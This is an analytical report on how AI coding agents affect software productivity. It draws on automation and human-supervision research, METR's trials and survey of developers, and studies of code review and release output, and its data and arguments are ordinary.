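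| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to help in routine conditions and to hurt after a failure. The pattern was stronger in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, although that figure comes from only two experiments. AI agents choose and carry out their own actions, so they are among the kinds of automation where recovery is worse.

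Rank correlations show an effect's direction and consistency, but not its size. A figure of −0.34 could describe experiments in which recovery took 5% longer or five times as long. The participants were also students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If they are right, the same doubt applies to predictions about software teams.

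Some experiments found that automation helped people deal with trouble. Bainbridge describes one by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, probably because they no longer had to steer at the same time. In work by Ephrath and Young, people did better by hand when controlling one simple thing, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that the same machine is more useful to people who are overloaded than to people with time to spare. But in a study by Sinaiko, people let a computer do most of the work when there was little to do and often overrode it when there was a lot.

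### How long people need to regain control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to take control of an automated car when it asked them to or when something happened on the road. They reported 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

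Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what lengthens or shortens a handoff:

| Change in the driver's situation | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver has to act | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 seconds |
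| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Having taken over once before in the experiment | −1.00 second |

Drivers who have more time to take over take longer, because they check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to. They cite an earlier review of 11 studies in which drivers with more time took over later but also better. A very short take-over time can be a bad sign, because it often means the driver had to brake or swerve hard.

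Drivers also took longer to react when the car did more. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, the average reaction time in a typical urgent situation was 1.62 seconds when drivers had to keep watching the road and 2.15 seconds, about a third longer, when the car monitored the road for them. The model holds the urgency and the driver's other activities constant. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted.

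Partial automation doesn't reliably reduce drivers' mental effort either. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving.

These times are far too short to be much of a guide to a job that takes hours. Control rooms are a closer comparison. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to work out predictions and decisions they would need later, rather than to memorise instrument readings. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to go on.

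An engineer who returns to a project after an agent has worked on it also needs time to understand its current state. The earlier example of a four-hour task didn't count this time separately. Adding 15 minutes for it would lower the maximum speedup from 3.33 to 2.76, and adding 30 minutes would lower it to 2.35. Nobody knows whether the control room figures apply to code. A more reliable agent wouldn't eliminate this time, and an agent that does more between the engineer's visits could increase it.

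### How many machines one person can supervise

While an agent runs, workers can also direct other agents. In robotics, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to deal with it, including time spent thinking.

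A robot that needs attention for an interaction time IT and then runs alone for a neglect time NT takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of the person's time. The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a robot runs unattended for 30 minutes after each ten minutes of attention, it takes a quarter of a person's time, so one person can operate four. If the neglect time doubles to 60 minutes, one person can operate seven. But if the longer runs also need twice as much attention, 20 minutes each, the number falls back to four.

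Olsen and Goodrich warn that neglect time and interaction time aren't independent. In their example, a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the robot would need more attention overall. They also point out that a robot's neglect time goes up if it moves more slowly.

Unlike a task horizon, neglect time therefore depends on how fast the machine works. Suppose an agent completes a five-hour job in 30 minutes and each job needs ten minutes of the worker's attention. The worker can run four agents and hand over six jobs an hour. If a faster agent needs only 15 minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.5, but the worker still hands over six jobs an hour. The speedup depends on how much attention each job needs, and running several agents just keeps the worker from waiting.

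The attention each job needs probably rises with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to deal with, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into instructions. Their preliminary experiments strongly suggested that the total effort grows with fan-out. It takes longer to find the right robot among many, and the person has to remember more about each. If the robots have different abilities, the person has to adjust to those too. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of regaining context probably limits fan-out most, regardless of how capable the robots are. Software can choose the next robot, but this may make the robot's situation harder to understand, because the person doesn't know why the software chose it.

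The table shows how much this could matter. In the last column, each interaction takes six minutes plus one minute for every robot the person is running. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Neglect time | Fan-out if interactions always take 10 minutes | Fan-out if interactions grow in proportion to neglect time | Fan-out if interactions grow with the number of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
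| 60 minutes | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 120 minutes | 13 | 4 | 9 |

In the last column, a fourfold increase in neglect time raises the number of robots from four to nine, but each interaction takes 15 minutes instead of ten. If the robots do four times as much work between interactions, the person gets 2.7 times as much work out of each hour of attention. The gain is less than fourfold because each interaction takes longer.

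How long a robot runs alone also depends on its user. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, people often stepped in before the robot had detected any problem, because they could see it heading for a dead end. People who don't trust a robot step in sooner, and people who don't understand its abilities don't use them. Olsen and Wood's later paper, *Fan-out*, puts the time a robot is active into the equation instead of the time it could have run alone. If trust builds slowly, a longer horizon might not save attention until well after the agent has improved.

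The formula also assumes that every robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people who each controlled several unmanned aircraft, and argued that predictions of capacity must include the time the aircraft spend waiting. Slides from an MIT course on the paper list waits for the interaction itself, waits in a queue while the operator makes other decisions, and waits that arise because the operator has lost awareness of the situation. The waiting that the interaction time doesn't already cover lengthens each interruption in the same way as a longer interaction would:

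fan-out = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft can fly unattended for 30 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs ten minutes of interaction, one person can run four aircraft. Adding five minutes of waiting to each interaction reduces that to three.

Cummings and Mitchell found that waits caused by operators losing awareness of the situation reduced capacity by 36%, compared with a model that included no waiting. The system was highly automated and involved the operator only when there were exceptions, which should have kept queues and interactions short. A 36% reduction would lower a fan-out of seven to about four and a half.

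### Which findings apply to AI agents

Most people in these experiments had seconds or minutes to rescue a system that kept running. Code that an agent has written can wait until the next morning, and the worker can test it, throw it away or have the agent try again. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, as it is for an agent that works on a copy of some files. Bainbridge also concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

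Drivers' take-over times therefore don't apply to most work with agents. The poor performance seen after automation breaks down may not apply either, because much of it could come from people having to act before they understand the situation. Agents that change a live service are an exception, because the service keeps running while the worker works out what is happening.

Without time pressure, people still need to understand what the machine has done, but they can take as long as they need, as drivers did when they had more time. Someone working with an agent can avoid the damage from a rushed handoff by spending longer on it, which improves the work but reduces the speedup. Practice might shorten the handoff. Drivers were one second faster on their second take-over, which is more than a third of the average time, but understanding unfamiliar code is a much harder skill to learn than taking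 back a steering wheel.

Complacency could also affect people who review agents' work. A worker who has accepted 20 good results in a row, with several other agents waiting, is in a similar position to the participants whose automated routine performed consistently. However, reading finished code differs from watching for a rare malfunction, and the worker can choose a quiet moment for it. Automated tests can do some of the checking, as alarms do in a plant, but someone still has to notice when the tests check the wrong thing.

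In Lijo's model, workers have to audit hundreds of drafts before they know they can stop checking. Participants in the complacency experiment became less watchful after about 20 minutes. If people who use agents behave similarly, they will stop checking carefully long before they have good evidence that stopping is safe.

Losing skills doesn't depend on time pressure either. It happens over months or years, so these experiments were too short to measure how fast. The effect on speedup depends heavily on which skill fades. With a 64-hour horizon, the speedup on the four-hour task was 2.79. If workers get so out of practice that repairing a failure takes eight hours instead of four, it falls to 2.39. If instead checking takes them 72 minutes rather than 48, it falls to 2.18. Slower checking reduces the speedup more because workers check every result but repair only about one in 17. Once agents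 are reliable, a programmer's ability to read code may therefore matter more for speedup than the ability to write it.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. At one plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual control unless a manager was there. A programmer could similarly do an eighth of the work without AI, which by Amdahl's law would reduce the speedup from 2.79 to 2.28. In this example, the practice would be worth the time if it prevented the slowdown in checking, but not if it only prevented the slowdown in repairs.

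Workers could also keep more of the decisions. The pooled experiments suggest that people recover better if they still choose what to do, so an engineer who designs a program and has an agent write it will probably understand the result better than one who delegates both. This might shorten checking and repairs, but it makes the handoff longer. The engineer might still lose some understanding, since people in the 1999 experiment recovered worse even when the machine carried out the actions.

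The limits on supervising several machines also apply to agents, but waiting does less harm because a coding agent that waits for an answer usually just finishes later, whereas an aircraft that waits too long may be lost. The 36% loss that Cummings and Mitchell found would delay the work without taking up more of the worker's time. The time needed to understand each agent's situation would still limit how much one person can get done.

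In METR's transcripts of its staff's coding sessions, the person with the highest estimated time savings ran more than two agents at once on average. Under the fan-out formula, a person can run two agents if each works alone for as long as it takes to direct it, and three if each works alone for twice that long. If METR's staff were running as many agents as they could, their agents needed attention a large part of the time, but they may have been able to run more.

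## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

METR has twice measured speedup directly, by timing software developers at their own work with and without AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI slowed them down. In the second, which began that August, AI probably sped them up, but so many developers no longer wanted to work without it that METR doesn't trust its estimate of the gain. The horizons of the best models grew several-fold between the trials, so we can use the results to compare growth in horizons with growth in speedup.

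### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any that would take longer than about two hours. After they forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

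The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, as decided by coin flip. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

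Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is random variation. AI multiplies the time by e^β. Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, and including the forecast corrects for this. The raw averages differed by 34%, but after the correction, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speedup factor of 0.84.

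The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%, even though it had slowed them down. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged AI's average effect, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

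Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. A few said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference.

### Where the developers' time went

METR's staff and contractors labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 74 recordings that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for the AI. They also had to write prompts, and were idle more often. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) suggests that waiting for AI may break people's concentration.

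The recordings may understate how much AI slowed developers down. Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set, partly because long videos cost more to label.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. After rejecting a change, they either tried another prompt or gave up on the AI's attempt. One developer lost at least an hour this way before writing the code by hand. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

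Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often not good enough to use.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

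The trial was too small to measure how much each of these factors contributed. But the developers' familiarity with their projects matters for any forecast based on horizons, because AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, while METR measures task length by how long people without that familiarity take.

### Autonomous agents on the same tasks

In August 2025, METR tested how well an agent could do 18 of the trial's tasks alone (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which has a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR scored the agent's code with tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent couldn't see.

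The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's curve predicts about 44% for a model with a one-hour horizon on tasks of this length, so the horizon was a good guide to how often the agent's code would work.

It was a poor guide to whether the code was usable as written. METR manually reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

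| Problem | Share of the 11 pull requests that failed the tests | Share of the four that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in core functionality, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request ready to merge, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for those that failed.

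The formula for the four-hour task included no repair time for successful work. Here, even the code that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repair, a third of the average time the maintainers took to do a task themselves. An agent that passed every test but whose code still needed that much repair could make the maintainers at most three times as fast, even if they spent no time specifying the task or checking the result. If the agent's pass rate on the reviewed tasks rose from 27% to 100%, the average repair time would fall by only 38%.

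These figures are rough because METR's reviewers estimated the repair times themselves instead of asking the maintainers, and only four of the pull requests had passed the tests. The projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and METR used a basic agent that a better design might outperform. METR noticed that the agent made decent progress on documentation and tests even when it fell short, so these skills could be improving as fast as the ability to write working code.

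### Objections to the early-2025 trial

The developers may have needed more practice. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suggested that the trial mainly measured how much learning to work with AI slows developers down. Nate Rush, a co-author of the METR paper, replied that some studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than these had. More than 90% of the developers had also used language models before, which gave them some practice at prompting, the skill that most outside reviewers had asked about before they knew the result.

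The trial offers little evidence that a few weeks of practice would have helped. The slowdown was similar when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and it didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The only developer then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after the paper appeared, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported more than 100 hours of experience. With both included, the estimated effect for experienced Cursor users is about zero.

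Rush accepts that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn. But people who have used AI for that long might get worse at working without it, which would increase the measured speedup even if they were no faster with AI than before.

Newman considers whether the developers tried especially hard on the tasks without AI, to beat the AI. That effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown didn't change during the trial. Some developers also used AI more than they normally would. Those who used it as much as usual lost less time but still weren't faster with it.

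AI might also have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, though this difference could easily be due to chance. But the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks lost less time than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

The small and unusual sample, 16 experts on mature projects, is a harder objection to answer. Becker and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to most developers, and they think AI could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments that found speedups often used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server.

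The confidence interval of 2% to 39% covers only the uncertainty within this trial. A later reanalysis estimated how much the result might change if researchers repeated the trial with other developers and projects. A single trial can't show how much trials differ, so the reanalysis used the variation among randomised trials in medicine and economics. If trials of AI tools vary as much as medical ones, a repeat could find that tasks take anywhere from half as long to 2.4 times as long with AI. The probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such trials was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Although the trial is good evidence about the 16 developers who took part, it is therefore weak evidence about developers in general.

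### The late-2025 trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

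| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI made either group faster. METR still thinks AI probably sped up both groups, and that the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. Its main reason is that the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI were less likely to be in the trial.

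An increasing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

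METR notes that this selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But even a few withheld tasks could bias the estimate substantially if they are long. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 4% less time with AI, and withholds one that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. The trial would find a speedup of 1.04, while the speedup across all ten tasks would be 1.97.

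But if the 20-hour task was a Cadillac task, worth only three hours of other work, the uplift in value across the ten tasks is just 1.09. To correct for withheld tasks, METR would need to know both their value and how long they would have taken.

An outside reanalysis of METR's published data roughly indicates the likely size of the bias. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained the most. If half the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the high end of this sample, the overall reduction would be about 20%, a speedup of 1.25 times. But AI might have sped up the missing developers and tasks far more than any in the sample.

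Developers who ran several agents in parallel often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If they counted the agent's running time, their reports would make AI look slower than it was. METR considers these developers' times unreliable.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and experiments in which each developer either always or never uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave everyone the same task and varied only which AI model they used, so that nobody had to work without AI.

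### What technical workers say about their own speedup

Surveys avoid this problem, because people can estimate what AI does for them without giving it up. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

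METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because Cadillac tasks raise speed more than value. In its example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI has a speedup of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 for the week, even if AI speeds up nothing else.

METR thinks the reported gains in value are plausible but could well be too high. It looked closely at seven people who gave a figure of at least ten on two or more of the questions about value. It could see public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of the answers from two others and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspects that this increased the quantity of output more than its value.

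METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or too pessimistic. Their work may also benefit less from AI. The sample could be unusual in other ways, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Developers in that trial believed their speedup was 1.25, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, their speedup would be about 2 instead of 3, and their uplift in value would be between 0.9 and 1.3. But there is no strong reason to think the error stayed the same, because the tools and how people used them had changed a lot in a year.

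### Growth in speedup compared with growth in horizons

The best models had horizons of about an hour when the first trial began and roughly three and a half to five hours during the second. METR (2026) estimates that these horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after March 2025.

The speedup rose from 0.84 for all the developers in the first trial to 1.22 for those who came back, a factor of 1.45. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for this factor runs from about 1.05 to 2. Horizons grew by a factor of four to six, well above even the top of that interval, so each doubling of the horizon went with a speedup roughly 16% to 21% higher.

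Developers had also gained experience with AI, and new tools let agents do more of the work. The ten who returned were still willing to do half their tasks without AI, so they may have benefited less from it than those who stayed away.

The survey shows a similar pattern over a longer period. When METR used the same wording to ask about different years, respondents' median estimate of their uplift in value rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026. Over the same year, the longest horizon grew from about one hour to about 12, though the later figure is very uncertain. Respondents expected an uplift of 2.5 by March 2027. A constant overestimate would make all the uplift figures too high without changing how fast they grew.

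Calculating the time delegation takes can roughly reproduce the change between the trials. For a two-hour task, we assume, as in the four-hour example, that specifying the task and checking the result take 30% of the task's length, and that the developer does the whole task by hand if the AI fails. Lengthening the horizon from one hour to five raises the speedup from 1.03 to 1.71. If cleaning up successful work also takes a third of the task's length, as METR found in its agent test, the speedup rises from 0.93 to 1.21.

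That is close to what METR measured, although the 30% is an assumption and the match could be a coincidence. With this much cleanup, even an agent that always passed the tests would give a speedup of only 1.58, instead of 3.33. Further gains would then depend heavily on whether newer agents write code that maintainers can merge without changes, which a horizon based on automatic tests doesn't measure.

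## Code review and acceptance at a company that doubled its output

METR's trials timed the developers who wrote each change, but not the colleagues who reviewed it. On most software teams, someone other than the author reads a pull request before it becomes part of the product. If agents let authors write twice as many pull requests, reviewers have to spend less time on each or let the work pile up.

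*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company that doubled its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

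### How much of the doubling came from AI

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

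On this estimate, AI raised output per developer by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% came when people started using AI, and the rest as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

Developers probably didn't raise their output just by splitting work into smaller pull requests to meet a target, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They were also active on about one more day a month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The records don't measure the code's value, so the extra code could still be worth less than the old code.

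Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down developers who worked on mature projects.

The longest task horizon grew from about one hour to about 12 over roughly the same period. Each doubling of the horizon therefore went with about 11% more output per developer if AI multiplied output by 1.46, and 23% more if AI caused the whole increase. METR's two trials gave 16% to 21% per doubling. But developers at the company also used AI far more, with monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rising from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of heavier use from that of better models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

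### Who reviewed the extra code

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests before the target | Share at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
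| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Applying these shares to the average developer's output shows that careful review grew little. Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about eight per developer each month to about nine. Of the 23 extra pull requests, only about one got a written comment, about ten got a person's approval without comment, and about 12 got no human review.

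A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully, or may have become complacent, like the people who monitored a reliable machine. The data from He and colleagues can't show which was more common.

Reviewers may have had time to review more. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study. Six a month would have been enough to keep up with the growth, which seems manageable. But a few people reviewed far more than the median, and they may have been the only ones who knew some parts of the code well enough to review them.

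Authors also waited longer for decisions on AI-written pull requests. He et al. compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. They received about 9% more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision, so rework by the authors probably didn't cause the delay.

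Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from start to finish for merged pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025. It then fell, mostly because fewer pull requests went through careful review. For those that got a written comment from a person, the 90th percentile rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

Less human review didn't lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier in general.

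This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about defects that customers find months later or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI, and its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

Public code shows a related pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early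 2024, so part of the difference comes from who they are and how they work.

### How a gain shrinks on the way to users

A merged pull request still has to become a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at several stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, then compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks later.

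The gains were largest for lines of code and much smaller for releases, the published versions of a program. In the table, a commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together. The last column is the sum of the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from autocomplete predicted by the formula below | Measured gain from all AI tools |
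|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Extra code is of little use if nobody has time to review it, test it and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two inputs. An elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs are only useful in fixed proportions, and a high one that either can easily replace the other. If human effort stays the same and a stage receives x times as much input, its output grows by a factor of:

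y = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the estimated weight of the input from the previous stage, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity. As x grows, the first term vanishes and y approaches 1.59, so an unlimited supply of code can't raise the next stage's output by more than 59%. The stage after that gains at most 32%, and releases eventually gain at most 9%. Autocomplete more than tripled the amount of code, which was already enough to achieve nearly all of that gain.

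The formula fits autocomplete well partly because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match the autocomplete figures. They call the model highly stylised. It fits agents much less well. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, more than twice the formula's maximum for a tool that only writes code. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with the later stages, and that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process.

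Longer horizons may matter more than the formula suggests, because an agent that can work for longer may be able to take over testing and release as well as coding, which would raise the maximum gain.

Some evidence also suggests that better models increase the gain directly. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the effect on commits was roughly stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. There was no such rise among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same. He and colleagues attributed most of the growth at their company to accumulated use, but couldn't rule out that better models caused it.

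The averages overstate the effect on total output because the least active developers gained most. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. Weighting each group by its earlier number of commits gives an increase of about 70%, compared with the reported average of 109%.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. Adopters of one showed no lasting increase in commits, and adopters of the other showed a 23% increase, so a burst of activity can explain only a small part of the gain from agents.

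Demand for software doesn't seem to have grown with supply. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps may be worse or harder to find, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

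Company data seem to show a similar gap. Jellyfish supplied the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton with data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Jellyfish reports that coding got faster without an apparent loss of quality, but that business results hadn't caught up.

Pull requests, which doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, are in the middle of Demirer and colleagues' table. On GitHub, a 30% gain in releases accompanied a 150% gain in pull requests. He and colleagues had no release records, so they couldn't check whether the company's releases lagged its pull requests by as much. Counting releases also understates the benefit if each release contains more improvements than before.

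### What reviewers check that tests do not

Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to test. Reviewers also judge whether a change suits the rest of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an agent that edited the documentation for a data tool. A reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function for large batches, and suggested making it more prominent. That function was in a file the agent hadn't touched, and nobody would have had a reason to include it in a test of the agent's change.

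Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many references. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need to know code outside the change probably comes more from the size of a project than from a weakness of agents.

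Earlier research that Farrag reviews found that most defects caught in code review make the code harder to understand and change, but don't affect what it does. Reviewers also learn about the project by reading the code. A team that stops reviewing loses some of that knowledge, and its members may take longer to fix the code when it fails.

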